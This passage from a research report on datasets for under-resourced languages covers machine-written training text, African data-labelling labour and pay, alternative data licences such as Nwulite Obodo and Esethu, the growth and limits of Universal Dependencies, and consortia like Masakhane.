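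Developers can also use a model to generate new examples. This costs very little per sentence, but the quality depends on how well the model handles the language. *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages* found that language models supported only 41 African languages, leaving more than 98% unsupported. For most of the 173 languages at the bottom of the Pretoria harvest, a model has probably been trained on too little text to generate more.

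The benefits of machine-written training text are uncertain even in larger languages. In *The Art of Asking*, adapting machine-written examples to local cultures helped less than making them harder. Such text could also teach models an artificial version of a language. Leading models already handle machine-translated Yoruba better than human-translated Yoruba, and training on more machine-written text could widen that gap.

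Translation and synthetic examples therefore seem most promising as a supplement for languages such as Swahili and Hausa, where models are reasonably fluent and many people can check the output, and least promising for the languages with the least data.

Using models in this way also makes local projects depend on foreign companies, mostly American ones. For *Lugha-Llama*, Buzaaba, Wettig and colleagues took Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and trained it further on a corpus that includes 16 African languages. Their models did better than any other open model on two African benchmarks. Starting from Llama saved them the high cost of training a model from scratch, but they had to accept Meta's licence.

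A project has less control over its work if it relies on a model available only as a paid service. The company can change its prices or withdraw the model, and the team may then be unable to extend its dataset in the same way. OpenAI's terms have also long barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, so if a university publishes training examples written by GPT, other developers may be unsure whether they can use them.

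## Who does the labelling, and who owns the result?

Much of the labelling behind machine learning happens in poorer countries, but institutions there own few widely used datasets. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) cites estimates that the labelling market covers at least 75 countries and that most workers are in lower-income regions. *Where does AI come from?* (2025) lists India, Kenya, Brazil, Argentina and Venezuela among the hubs for this work. But none of the eight datasets that Koch and colleagues found in more than 500 papers came from an institution in these five countries.

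Labelling is a service, and the client who pays for it normally keeps the result. The GeoDE team, for example, owns all the photographs that it paid people in six regions to take.

### The chain from client to worker

The client, often a technology company, decides what needs labelling and writes the guidelines. It then hires an outsourcing contractor, which recruits and trains workers, checks their output and returns the labels. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) describes how other clients use online platforms such as Appen and Microworkers, where people take on small tasks as independent "work providers". Contractors use human managers to supervise workers, while platforms mostly use software.

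Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, identified 17 companies that do labelling or content moderation (deciding what a social network should remove). The two kinds of work overlap because platforms use moderators' decisions to train software that detects banned posts. Six of the companies have headquarters in Africa, five in North America and four in Europe. Ten have operations in Africa, across 43 countries. Some of the others, such as Sigma AI, have no office there but hire Africans to work remotely.

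The clients are mostly North American and European, but some are Chinese. One of the study's co-authors had moderated posts for TikTok, which belongs to the Chinese company ByteDance, through a contractor called Majorel. The study is more reliable on where the contractors operate than on their size. It lists Africashore as having more than three million employees, which can't be right.

Pidoux and colleagues also surveyed 81 workers, nearly all of them current or former content moderators and most of them in Kenya. Of the 58 who answered the question about pay, 34 earned between $251 and $500 a month, and another 13 earned less. For someone who works 22 eight-hour days a month, that range is roughly $1.40 to $2.80 an hour. The researchers put average earnings in Kenya at $590 a month.

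Of the 63 people who answered the question about contract length, 15 had contracts of less than three months and seven had no contract. About 61% worked more than eight hours a day, although only 44% had contracts for such long days. One moderator described nine-hour days with five-minute breaks. Most respondents also complained of emotional stress (86%) and fear of reprisals for speaking up (83%).

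These figures don't describe the whole industry. A union of content moderators distributed the questionnaire, and five of its officers co-wrote the study. Most respondents were out of work, and 48 of the 68 who named an employer had worked for a single contractor, Sama. Only three respondents did labelling and no moderation. Outlining cars in photographs is presumably less distressing than reviewing violent posts, so the stress figure in particular may be too high for ordinary labelling.

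Sama, a San Francisco company that had a large office in Nairobi, called itself an "ethical AI company". Pidoux and colleagues cite a *Time* investigation which found that its Kenyan staff earned less than $2 an hour for classifying disturbing material to help train ChatGPT. In April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 job cuts in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). Seven months later it was liquidating, and it blamed lawsuits in a letter to creditors (Perrigo, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, 2026). More than 100 former outsourcing workers in Kenya are seeking accountability for their working conditions (Nabiswa, *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*).

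### What stays in the country

When a contractor closes, its clients still have the labelled data. The workers' experience stays in the country, and some of it is useful for building datasets. One of the union's officers, for example, had been both a labeller and a quality analyst at Sama. Some of the profits and senior jobs may also stay in Africa, since five of the ten companies with African operations have their headquarters there.

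But workers who follow a client's guidelines get little practice in designing a dataset, which includes deciding what to collect and how to define the categories. Confidentiality agreements, which two-thirds of respondents listed as a problem, can also make it hard for workers to show a new employer what they have done.

Sama, then called Samasource, made much larger claims about its effect on careers. It said workers' incomes rose fourfold after four years and that it wanted them to move on within two. Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, questions whether this happened. If workers did leave within two years, much of the gain must have come from later jobs, so the claim depends on what they did next.

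It is unclear whether low-paid labelling leads to better-paid expert work. A degree doesn't seem to be enough, because all the union officers who worked on the study had one. Contractors that compete on price may also struggle to win the most specialised work, such as writing problems for mathematics benchmarks like FrontierMath. Even if universities in India or Kenya supplied the mathematicians, and the work paid better, the client would normally still own the problems.

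Language models are already taking over some of the checking. *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge whether machine transcripts in 19 African languages kept the speakers' meaning. The model scored 19,903 transcripts. Native speakers scored only 99, all in Akan or Amharic, and the correlation between their scores and the model's was 0.71.

People still had to write the correct transcripts for comparison. Even after training on the new recordings, the best of the three speech recognition models had an average word error rate of 42%, so transcribers in these languages seem hard to replace. Sama's job cuts were reportedly caused by a lost contract and lawsuits, so they are not good evidence of automation either.

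### Licences that treat users differently

An institution that makes its own dataset can set the terms of use through a licence, which permits uses that the law would otherwise forbid. The most common are the standard licences from the non-profit Creative Commons. CC BY lets anyone copy, adapt and sell the material if they give credit. Adding "NC" rules out commercial use, and adding "SA" (share-alike) requires any published adaptations to use the same licence. With CC0, the institution gives up as many of its rights as the law allows.

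All of these give a student in Accra and a large company in California the same rights. Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, argue that this is unfair because the company has far more computers, staff and money with which to exploit the data. They led the work on an alternative, the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, which came out in 2024. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, from a law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi that helped develop it, goes through its main clauses:

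- **Definitions.** The dataset provider grants the rights. The standard recipient is a citizen and resident of a developing country, so a Nigerian researcher at the University of Michigan would apparently not qualify.
- **Users in developing countries.** They can use, change and share the data without paying, but must put adapted versions under the same licence and keep them within developing countries. They can use the data commercially only in markets outside those countries.
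- **Everyone else.** They have the same share-alike duty and must also pay royalties or provide another benefit before using the data. Okorie and Omino suggest access to computers or an equal part in the resulting project.
- **Termination.** Anyone who breaks the terms loses their rights, but gets them back by correcting the problem within 30 days. If a country stops counting as developing, its users have five years to adjust.

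The 30-day rule is also in the current Creative Commons licences. The main differences are the two groups of users and the payment.

The commercial rule for developing countries is hard to reconcile with the aim of helping local companies. Okorie and Omino explain that users there cannot sell their own communities products made with the data. This protects people from paying for something they helped to create, but it would stop a Kenyan start-up from selling a Dholuo speech app in Kenya, where most of its customers would be. Dholuo is the language of the first community to adopt the licence, a group of data collectors at Maseno University, according to CIPIT's *NOODL*.

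The Esethu framework avoids this problem. Rajab, Aremu and colleagues created it for a dataset of people reading aloud in isiXhosa, a major South African language (*The Esethu Framework*, 2025). Most of the team worked at the AI company Lelapa AI or the transcription company Way With Words. Anyone can use the dataset for research under a non-commercial, share-alike Creative Commons licence. Commercial users have to request a separate agreement and pay a fee, which the team waives for African organisations.

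A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if Africans are its largest shareholders. The commercial agreement also requires the owners to spend all of the fees on new datasets in isiXhosa or, if both parties agree, another African language. Speakers therefore benefit when a later project hires them, but don't receive royalties on recordings they have already made.

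The dataset is small, with ten hours of speech from eight people. Rajab and colleagues project that fees could increase it to 893 hours within a year, assuming that monthly income starts at 1% of the original cost and grows by 20% each quarter. Total income in the first year, as a share of the original cost, would then be

$$3 \times 0.01 \times (1 + 1.2 + 1.2^2 + 1.2^3) \approx 0.16$$

At the original cost per hour, that would pay for about 1.6 more hours. Adding 883 hours would cost about 88 times the original amount, so the projection must depend on much cheaper recording, far more income or an assumption that the paper doesn't state. The projection is not evidence that the framework can pay for itself.

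### Guardianship instead of release

The Kaitiakitanga licences come from Te Hiku Media, a charity that five Māori tribes in northern New Zealand set up to promote their language. New Zealand is a Western country by this report's definition, but the Māori are an Indigenous people whose language the government long suppressed. "Kaitiakitanga" roughly means "guardianship". In *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), the charity says it does not consider itself the owner of the recordings in its archive.

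Te Hiku Media, a charity, digitised thousands of hours of radio and other recordings and built speech recognition for Māori. It has separate licences for its apps and for Papa Reo, the online service behind its language tools. The licence for Rongo, a pronunciation app, covers recordings that learners make. The app processes these on the learner's device and sends them to Te Hiku Media only if the learner chooses to share them. Te Hiku Media then becomes the guardian of the recordings and can use them to improve its models or for Māori-led research, but only for purposes that fit Māori customs and help the language.

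Anyone who wants to use Papa Reo must sign a binding agreement, according to *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024). The agreement bans surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and building Māori corpora. Under Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, the charity remains guardian of the service, and anyone who submits data remains guardian of that data.

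| | CC BY | Nwulite Obodo | Esethu | Papa Reo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research use | Free for everyone | Free in developing countries; others pay or provide a benefit | Free for everyone | Signed agreement |
| Commercial use | Free for everyone | Depends on the user's country and market | Separate agreement; no fee for African organisations | Must fit Māori customs and values |
| Adapted datasets | Any licence, with credit | Same licence | Same licence for research versions | Users may not build Māori corpora |

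Papa Reo differs from the others mainly in giving outsiders access to a tool but not to the files behind it. Te Hiku Media can therefore refuse a request or cut off a user, whereas a university that has put its files online can't take back the copies others have downloaded.

### Who owns WAXAL?

Google's speech collection WAXAL shows how hard it can be to say who owns a dataset. The version that Diack and colleagues describe covers 27 African languages and has grown to more than 14,100 hours of speech, about 2,340 of them transcribed, plus 247 hours of studio recordings. Makerere University in Uganda, the University of Ghana, the Rwandan organisation Digital Umuganda, and two companies, Media Trust and Loud and Clear, collected the data with technical support from Google. If datasets were counted by last author, WAXAL would still be credited to Google alone.

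Diack and colleagues write that these partners "retained full ownership of the collected data". But the dataset is on Google's Hugging Face account under CC BY, so anyone can copy, adapt and sell it without paying. The partners can't withdraw that permission from users who follow the terms. They could offer the same recordings under a different licence, but few companies would pay for files they can download free. Their ownership of the released data amounts mainly to a right to be credited, though their contracts with Google may give them further rights.

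The people who recorded the speech have even less control. Diack and colleagues write that all participants consented to "research release under a permissive license", though the CC BY license also allows commercial products. They say annotators earned well above the local average hourly pay but give no figure.

The release benefits other developers as well as Google. The table shows average word error rates on WAXAL's test recordings before and after training on the dataset.

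| Model | Developer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n 2B | Google | 98% | 43% |
| Whisper-Large-v3 | OpenAI | 123% | 51% |
| MMS-1B | Meta | 51% | 42% |

All three developers are American, but anyone can download these models, so a team in Kampala could train them on the same data. The first figure for MMS covers only 17 of the 19 languages, because the original model didn't support the other two.

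### The dispute over open release

The practical argument for open licences is that researchers know what CC BY allows and can combine datasets that use it without asking a lawyer each time. Data under different share-alike licences is harder to combine. Nwulite Obodo and Esethu's research licence each require adapted versions to keep the same terms, so a team probably couldn't legally publish a corpus that merged data from both. Teams building large multilingual collections may leave such datasets out, and the languages in them would then remain rare in training data.

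Some communities have withheld data completely. Rajab and colleagues describe a project that collected more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, with English translations. The team did not release the sentences because no licence designed for African data would have benefited the people who created the sentences.

The case against open release is that richer companies can profit first. Okorie and Omino illustrate this with a story in which African researchers release a corpus under CC0, and a technology giant uses it to build a translation tool that local schools can't afford. The story is based on their conversations with African researchers and is not a documented case. It is plausible, since CC0 would allow everything the company does, but a competitor could use the same corpus to offer a cheaper tool.

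A restrictive licence helps only if companies obey it, and Okorie and Omino concede that data owners may be unable to trace those who don't. Dataset makers already take a great deal of speech and video from YouTube despite its terms, and a university in Kenya has far less money for lawyers than YouTube's owner, Google. Okorie and Omino therefore want governments to set and enforce standards for how AI developers use other people's data.

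Some researchers who dislike the standard licences still use them. *Swivuriso* (2025) presented the South African speech recordings from African Next Voices under CC BY, while criticising standard licences as inadequate for African data. A few months earlier, *Mafoko* (2025), a collection of technical terms in South African languages, had used Nwulite Obodo. The people who collect the data can't always choose the licence, because some funders require a particular open one. Okorie and Omino want funders to let them choose. Their work on Nwulite Obodo received money from the Mozilla Foundation and Meta. Meta would have to pay or provide a benefit to use data released under that licence.

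## How did Universal Dependencies reach more than 180 languages?

Universal Dependencies (UD) is a free collection of treebanks, texts in which people have annotated the grammar of every sentence. Its November 2025 release covers 186 languages, and the project lists more than 600 contributors. It grew this large mainly by converting existing treebanks and accepting very small new ones. Common rules and automatic checks keep the treebanks compatible.

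A UD file gives each word its own row. The table shows the main columns for the sentence "The children read old books".

| No. | Word | Lemma | Part of speech | Head | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | the | DET | 2 | det |
| 2 | children | child | NOUN | 3 | nsubj |
| 3 | read | read | VERB | 0 | root |
| 4 | old | old | ADJ | 5 | amod |
| 5 | books | book | NOUN | 3 | obj |

Each word's lemma is its dictionary form. Its head is the number of the word it depends on, and its relation is the kind of dependence. "Children" is the subject (nsubj) of word 3, "read", and "books" is the object (obj) of "read". "Read" is the main word of the sentence, so its head is 0. The full files have other columns, including one for features such as plural number.

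*Universal Dependencies v2* (Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2020) describes a scheme that uses the same 17 parts of speech and 37 grammatical relations for every language. It links nouns and verbs directly to each other and attaches small words such as "the" and "of" to them, which makes languages easier to compare. English marks a noun as definite with a separate word, "the", Swedish uses an ending, and Czech has no marking, but in all three the subject depends on the verb in the same way.

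A UD word can be shorter or longer than the text between two spaces. Annotators split the French "au" into "à" and "le", and the Spanish "dámelo" ("give it to me") into three words. In Vietnamese, where spaces separate syllables, one word can contain a space.

### Three schemes become one

Before UD, treebanks followed many annotation schemes. A parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, could seem much worse at Portuguese than at Swedish merely because the two treebanks linked words differently.

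UD merged three earlier tools. Researchers at Stanford had designed a set of grammatical relations, at first for English. Researchers at Google had published a short list of parts of speech for use across languages. Daniel Zeman of Charles University in Prague had created Interset, a common code for translating one treebank's grammatical labels into another's.

Universal Dependencies' *History of the UD Project* describes two earlier attempts to combine the Stanford and Google annotation schemes. One produced treebanks for six languages in 2013 and 11 in 2014. The other, HamleDT, covered 30 languages in 2014 by converting existing treebanks. The groups behind these projects then together published the first UD guidelines in October 2014. Their first release, in January 2015, covered ten languages, a third as many as HamleDT.

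The rules of Universal Dependencies come mostly from the United States and Europe, although the dataset is international. Joakim Nivre of Uppsala University in Sweden was one of the founders, according to *Ten Years of Universal Dependencies*. De Marneffe, Manning and two colleagues wrote the main account of the theory, *Universal Dependencies* (2021), while working at Ohio State, Stanford, Uppsala and Charles University. The group that set the guidelines also included two researchers from Google and two from Israel.

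### How hundreds of teams build one dataset

Teams cannot add to the shared lists of parts of speech and relations, but they can divide relations into subtypes. For example, many treebanks use "nsubj:pass" for the subject of a passive verb. Teams can also create features for their own language. A program that supports only the shared lists can ignore these additions and still read the treebank.

Each treebank has its own team and its own GitHub repository, a folder with a full history of changes. A small task force combines the treebanks into a release every six months. Universal Dependencies' *UD release checklist for the task force* describes the procedure.

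Teams must finish their changes by a freeze date two weeks before the release. A program on a server in Prague checks the files against the rules, and only treebanks that pass can go into the release, though some older ones are exempt. Another program looks for sentences that appear in both the training and test files of a language, because a parser could score well on those by memorizing them. The teams then look over the finished package before an archive at Charles University stores it under a permanent address. Nobody can change the data after that, so two researchers who use release 2.17 work with the same sentences.

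A late or faulty treebank doesn't hold up the others, since it can join the next release six months later. Contributors also get academic credit, because the archive lists each of them as an author of the release.

Far fewer people run the project than its list of contributors suggests. The checklist names the person the task force should contact about each of several follow-up jobs, and its writer does at least one of those jobs personally. The releases might stop if a few people in Prague left, though the treebanks would survive.

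Some of the money also comes from the Czech education ministry in Prague. The ministry funds LINDAT/CLARIAH-CZ, the research infrastructure that hosts the files, and is listed in the archive's record for release 2.6 of Universal Dependencies. Individual treebank teams find their own funding. For example, the US National Science Foundation pays for treebanks of Indigenous languages in Mexico and Guatemala, and a European Union programme paid for one of Occitan, a language of southern France.

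### Converting old treebanks

Annotating grammar by hand is slow. *Prague Dependency Treebank* (2026) describes a project that took almost 30 years to annotate almost four million tokens of Czech, or roughly 130,000 a year. At that rate, annotating the 37.4 million tokens in UD's May 2026 release would take about 280 years. This estimate overstates the work behind UD, because the Prague team also annotated meaning and the links between sentences.

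UD didn't have to repeat that work. Mikulová, Štěpánková and colleagues (2026) explain that the Prague annotation contains all the information needed for basic UD trees, so a program can produce most of the Czech data. Other teams converted a German treebank from Hamburg and a Swedish one that Lund University developed in the 1970s. Conversion also helped some institutions outside the West. The Hindi treebank comes from one that the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad had already made, and the Uyghur treebank comes from Xinjiang University.

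Converting existing treebanks favours countries that paid for them decades ago. Most African and Indigenous American languages had no treebank to convert, so teams had to start with whatever analysed text they could find. Grammar books are a common source, because linguists often print example sentences with a word-by-word explanation. One series of UD treebanks uses such examples to cover 14 languages of Mongolia, China and Russia.

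### Growth by release

The number of languages has risen with every release. The table uses the figures in Universal Dependencies' *Download UD treebanks*.

| Release | Date | Treebanks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | January 2015 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.2 | November 2015 | 37 | 33 |
| 2.1 | November 2017 | 102 | 60 |
| 2.5 | November 2019 | 157 | 90 |
| 2.10 | May 2022 | 228 | 130 |
| 2.16 | May 2025 | 319 | 179 |
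| 2.17 | November 2025 | 339 | 186 |

The amount of text has grown more slowly than the number of treebanks. According to the archive's records, *Universal Dependencies 2.6* (Zeman et al., 2020) contains 23.5 million tokens, *Universal Dependencies 2.10* (Zeman et al., 2022) contains 29.6 million, and *Universal Dependencies 2.16* (Zeman et al., 2025) contains 36.4 million. From version 2.6 to 2.16, the number of treebanks almost doubled, from 163 to 319, but the number of tokens rose by only 55%, so the average treebank shrank from about 144,000 tokens to 114,000.

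The amount of text has also grown more slowly. The collection gained about three million tokens a year from 2020 to 2022, and 2.3 million a year over the next three years. *Universal Dependencies 2.18* (Zeman, 2026) lists 37.4 million tokens for the May 2026 release, only one million more than a year earlier.

In late November 2026, the project's front page listed 226 languages, 40 more than release 2.17 covered. That is by far the largest rise in any year of the project. The list may already include treebanks from release 2.19, which was due that month. The page still named 2.18 as the latest release, but one of its treebank descriptions referred to version 2.19.

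### Which languages the growth reached

Nivre and colleagues report that Indo-European languages, which include most languages of Europe and many in Iran and South Asia, fell from 60% of UD's languages in release 2.1 to 53% in release 2.5. On the late-2026 list they make up 42%, or 95 of 226 languages, if creoles and mixtures of two languages count as separate groups, as in the earlier figures.

| Group | Release 2.5 (2019) | Late-2026 list |
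|---|---|---|
| All languages | 90 | 226 |
| Indo-European | 48 | 95 |
| Indo-Iranian branch, such as Hindi and Persian | 7 | 27 |
| Living African languages, except Arabic | 6 | 15 |
| Indigenous languages of the Americas | 1 | 27 |

The groups overlap, since Hindi and Afrikaans are both Indo-European. The Indo-European family also doesn't match Europe well, because it includes Bengali and Kurdish but not Finnish, Hungarian or Basque. Still, the table shows that most of the new languages are from outside Europe and that growth in the Americas has been especially fast.

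Universal Dependencies still covers only 15 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages. It has no treebank for Swahili, one of the most widely spoken, but has eight for Greek, including separate ones for Cypriot and the dialect of Lesbos. About 30 of the 226 languages, such as Hittite, Gothic and Old Irish, no longer have any native speakers. Their treebanks are valuable to historians but don't add to the number of living languages covered.

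A language also counts as soon as it has one valid treebank, however small. Teams often start by translating the Cairo sentences, a set of 20 examples, into their own language. Luxembourgish, Old English and Latgalian (a language of Latvia) have only these sentences so far. The treebank for Tswana, a major language of Botswana and South Africa, has 50 sentences, and the one for South Levantine Arabic has 100.

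According to Nivre and colleagues' word counts for release 2.5, 18 of the 90 languages had fewer than 10,000 words each, and together they had 0.2% of all the words. The release had 292 words of Tagalog, which has tens of millions of speakers, and more of Skolt Sámi, which has a few hundred speakers in Finland and Russia. Seven languages (German, Czech, Japanese, Russian, French, Arabic and Spanish) had just over half of the words. Indo-European languages were 53% of the total but had 78% of the words.

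Some of the small treebanks have since grown, as Nivre and colleagues expected. Tagalog now has two treebanks, and the University of the Philippines is developing one of them. But the average treebank size is falling, which suggests that new small treebanks are being added faster than the old ones grow.

### Where the makers work

Many of the descriptions on the project's front page don't name an institution, so counting the treebanks exactly by producer country would take a lot of tracing. The rest show that some treebanks were made where the language is spoken and others elsewhere. In South Asia, for example, the Hindi treebank comes from Hyderabad and the Bengali one from Begum Rokeya University in Rangpur, Bangladesh, but one of the two Tamil treebanks is based on work Loganathan Ramasamy did at Charles University in Prague.

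In the Americas, the treebank for Kadiwéu, an endangered Brazilian language, is named after Brazil's University of Campinas. MesoTree, an American-funded project, covers Cuicatec and a variety of Nahuatl in Mexico, and Uspanteko in Guatemala. A few people can account for much of this coverage. One linguist, Fabrício Ferraz Gerardi, annotated treebanks for at least nine of the 27 Indigenous languages that have them.

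None of the descriptions for the 15 living African languages mentions a university. The four Hausa treebanks cover dialects of Nigeria and Niger, and at least two of them use data from the Autogramm research project. The University of Jaén in Spain coordinates the treebank of ancient Egyptian. UD is therefore only weak evidence that African institutions can build treebanks, although it is good evidence that treebanks can be made for African languages.

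Asian institutions are easier to find. The University of Indonesia made treebanks of Indonesian and Javanese, and Boğaziçi University in Istanbul made several of Turkish. China is strong in other kinds of data but less prominent here. Google annotated one of the main Chinese treebanks, researchers at Paris Nanterre University annotated another, and City University of Hong Kong produced a third.

### Do universal categories fit every language?

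UD took its relations from a scheme that began with English, so they may not suit languages with very different grammar. Some of the best evidence for this objection comes from UD's own researchers, in Çöltekin and Dobrovoljc's *Proceedings of the Ninth Workshop on Universal Dependencies (UDW 2026)*.

Herrera and Kahane argue that the Universal Dependencies rules for relative clauses follow the main European pattern. In "the book that I read is long", the noun "book" stands outside the clause that describes it. Some languages put the noun inside the clause, as if English had "I read the book is long". Herrera and Kahane find that the current rules don't extend easily to such sentences. They propose new rules and apply them to languages including Mandarin, Bambara and Wolof.

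Even deciding what counts as a word can be difficult. IsiZulu and Sepedi, two related languages of South Africa, build verbs with similar prefixes, but isiZulu writes the prefixes as part of the verb and Sepedi writes them as separate words. If annotators follow the spelling, the two languages seem to differ more than they do. If they treat the whole verb as one word in both languages, as UD's principles suggest, the trees contain less information about how the verb works.

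De Marneffe and colleagues reply that the theory draws on a long tradition of comparing languages around the world and is a good basis for annotating very different ones. The project has also changed its rules as new languages joined. Version 2 of the guidelines, from December 2016, added features for the noun classes of Bantu languages and Wolof, and for languages that distinguish a "we" that includes the listener from one that doesn't. It also allowed Vietnamese words to contain spaces.

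Nivre and two other linguists, William Croft and Andre Coneglian, have started to check the scheme against the known range of human grammar. They found that it handles unusual kinds of predicate well, but that its guidelines don't discuss clauses with no real predicate and often hide the special function of such clauses. According to a companion review, UD handles chains of verbs well, which are common in West Africa and Southeast Asia, but is less suited to languages that build a noun into the verb. Nivre helped to found UD, so these assessments aren't independent, though they do include criticism. The objection seems right about particular constructions but too strong as a judgement of the whole scheme.

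Inconsistent annotation may be a bigger problem for users. In the same proceedings, Brosa-Rodriguez and Jimenez Lopez found 90 treebanks that assign gender and number to types of word that normally have neither, such as conjunctions. They warn that a shared scheme can make treebanks seem comparable when they are not.

### What treebanks are for now

UD's first purpose was to train and test parsers. Researchers usually score a parser by its labelled attachment score:

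$$\text{LAS} = \frac{\text{words with the correct head and relation}}{\text{all words}}$$

A parser that attached "old" to "read" in the example above but got everything else right would score 4/5, or 80%. International contests in 2017 and 2018 used UD to compare parsers, and by November 2019 people had downloaded or opened the collection more than 46,000 times.

Older translation and search systems often relied on a parser, but language models can translate and answer questions without one. Parsers now often use language models too. *Extending omnes flores for the EvaLatin 2026 Dependency Parsing Tasks* (Matsuda and Asahara, 2026) describes a parser made by training a multilingual language model on UD treebanks of 40 languages.

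Linguists use the treebanks to test general claims about language. For example, Faghiri, Gerdes and Kahane used UD data from 180 languages to test whether the phrases around a verb get shorter when there are more of them. They found that this tendency is widespread but not universal, since several languages show no effect or the opposite. Such a study needs many languages annotated in the same way, and even a small treebank can contribute.

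Researchers can also use treebanks to test language models on grammar. For *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) used UD to build more than 128,000 pairs of sentences in 101 languages. The sentences in each pair differ in one word, and only one sentence is grammatical, as in "the boys walk" and "the boys walks". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

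The team built the pairs automatically. A program searched the treebanks for verbs with a noun as their subject, which is easy because UD marks the subject in the same way in every language. It then had to find out whether the language really requires the verb to agree with the subject. To do this, it calculated how often the two match:

$$P(\text{verb has value } x \mid \text{subject has value } x, \text{word order})$$

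Here $x$ is a value such as "plural". A result close to 1 suggests a strict rule. When a plural subject comes before the verb, the figure is 0.989 in Dutch but 0.161 in Turkish, where a singular verb is also correct and more common. Without this check, a model could lose marks for preferring correct Turkish sentences.

Finally, the program replaced the verb with a form that breaks the rule. It took the forms from UniMorph, a database of word forms, and from the treebanks, which supplied forms for 61 languages that UniMorph lacks.

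Jumelet and colleagues tested 42 language models. Larger models did better, as did models tested in languages that were common in their training data. The models learned the grammar in the first round of training, and later training sometimes made them worse at it. Scores for the smallest languages are rough because a language needed only ten pairs to qualify, and with ten pairs, one mistake changes the score by ten percentage points.

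MultiBLiMP tests only subject-verb agreement, so it can't test languages that have none, and it doesn't measure whether a model understands anything. But it gave dozens of languages a grammar test that nobody had to write by hand, by reusing treebanks that people had annotated years earlier, probably without this use in mind.

Matsuda and Asahara used Universal Dependencies to track how a language model learns grammar. They took 24 saved versions of OLMo-2, an open model trained mostly on English, and gave each one a little extra training in parsing. The labelled attachment score exceeded 80% in 29 of 33 languages, but some relations, such as indirect objects, appeared late and remained unreliable in many of the languages.

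### What other datasets could copy

A speech or image project could adopt much of UD's organisation. It could set a short list of shared labels and let local teams add their own. Each team could control its own part, while a program checked that every recording had a transcript and a consent form before a dated release. Research consortia in other regions could share these tools instead of each building their own.

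Converting old recordings held by broadcasters or universities could also help. Te Hiku Media, for example, has digitised Māori radio broadcasts. But the rights to recordings may be harder to clear than the rights to a few hundred example sentences, and many languages have no archive to convert.

UD's low running costs depend on its small size. The treebanks in release 2.18 take up 652 megabytes to download. Stored as uncompressed audio at the quality commonly used for speech recognition, the 3,005 hours of Kenyan speech described earlier would take up about 350 gigabytes, more than 500 times as much. FineWeb, the English web corpus, has about 400,000 times as many tokens as UD. One university archive can easily host UD, but it might struggle to host a collection of speech or video in 200 languages.

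Small contributions are also more useful in UD than elsewhere. A linguist can learn something from 100 annotated sentences, but 100 short recordings are far too few to train a speech recogniser. A speech project that counted languages the way UD does could reach 200 and still have enough data for a product in very few of them.

Researchers and students annotate UD treebanks as part of their work and get publications or degrees in return. The treebank of Phrygian, an ancient language of Anatolia, began as a master's thesis in Belgium. A large speech project organised like UD would still have to find money to pay its speakers.

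## What have regional research consortia built?

Four large groups of researchers and volunteers have tried to do for other kinds of data what Universal Dependencies did for grammar. Masakhane works on African languages and SEACrowd on Southeast Asian ones. BigScience and Aya recruited worldwide, but a Western company organised each. All four produced usable datasets. They differ mainly in who paid and whether an organisation remained to continue the work.

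| | Masakhane | SEACrowd | BigScience | Aya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Volunteers, later a foundation | Researchers, many of them in Indonesia and Singapore | Hugging Face | Research arm of Cohere |
| Main dataset | Names in news text, 20 languages | Catalogue of 498 datasets, 980 languages | 1.6 terabytes of text, 46 languages and computer code | 204,000 instructions with answers, 65 languages |
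| Quality check | Annotators discuss disagreements | Organisers check each entry | Fluent speakers set the filters | Volunteers rate and edit each other's work |
| Main support | Western foundations, aid agencies and Google | Singapore's research foundation | French public computing | Cohere |
| Later history | Now awards grants | New image dataset in 2025 | Ended in 2022 | Dataset released in 2024 |

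### Masakhane's open membership

Jade Abbott and Laura Martinus, two machine learning engineers in South Africa, started Masakhane in 2019. African institutions were almost absent from language research at the time. By one count, authors at the field's main conferences listed 2,695 affiliations in one year, and only five were African.

*Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) describes how the group grew. The group had no entry requirements and recruited at the Deep Learning Indaba, a yearly machine learning school in Africa, then through Twitter, workshops and the press. Members met by video every week, voted on the agenda and followed tutorials for training a translation system on Google's free online computers. Within a year, more than 400 people from at least 20 countries had joined.

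In Masakhane, speakers of a language could choose the texts, train the systems and judge the results, rather than only supply data as they do in ordinary crowdsourcing. Their involvement turned up material that outsiders would probably have missed. For example, a translator in South Africa's parliament helped the group get documents that were public but hard to extract from the parliament's internal tools.

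The first large result was a set of 46 translation systems with test scores. Most translate from English into one of 39 African languages. Thirty-three members built them for the languages they cared about most. Most of the systems were trained on JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witnesses texts that researchers are no longer allowed to use, so the work would be hard to repeat today.

Members could also test the systems on text that wasn't religious. Eleven of them corrected 707 translations in ten days, including those of a questionnaire about COVID-19. The table gives BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the wording of a translation matches a reference. For the questionnaire, the reference was a member's correction of the same translation, which normally raises the score.

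| Language | Religious text | COVID-19 questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 22 | 0.3 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 23 | 3 |
| Fon | 31 | 15 |
| Hausa | 41 | 27 |
| Igbo | 35 | 12 |
| Yoruba | 39 | 86 |
| Shona | 31 | 31 |

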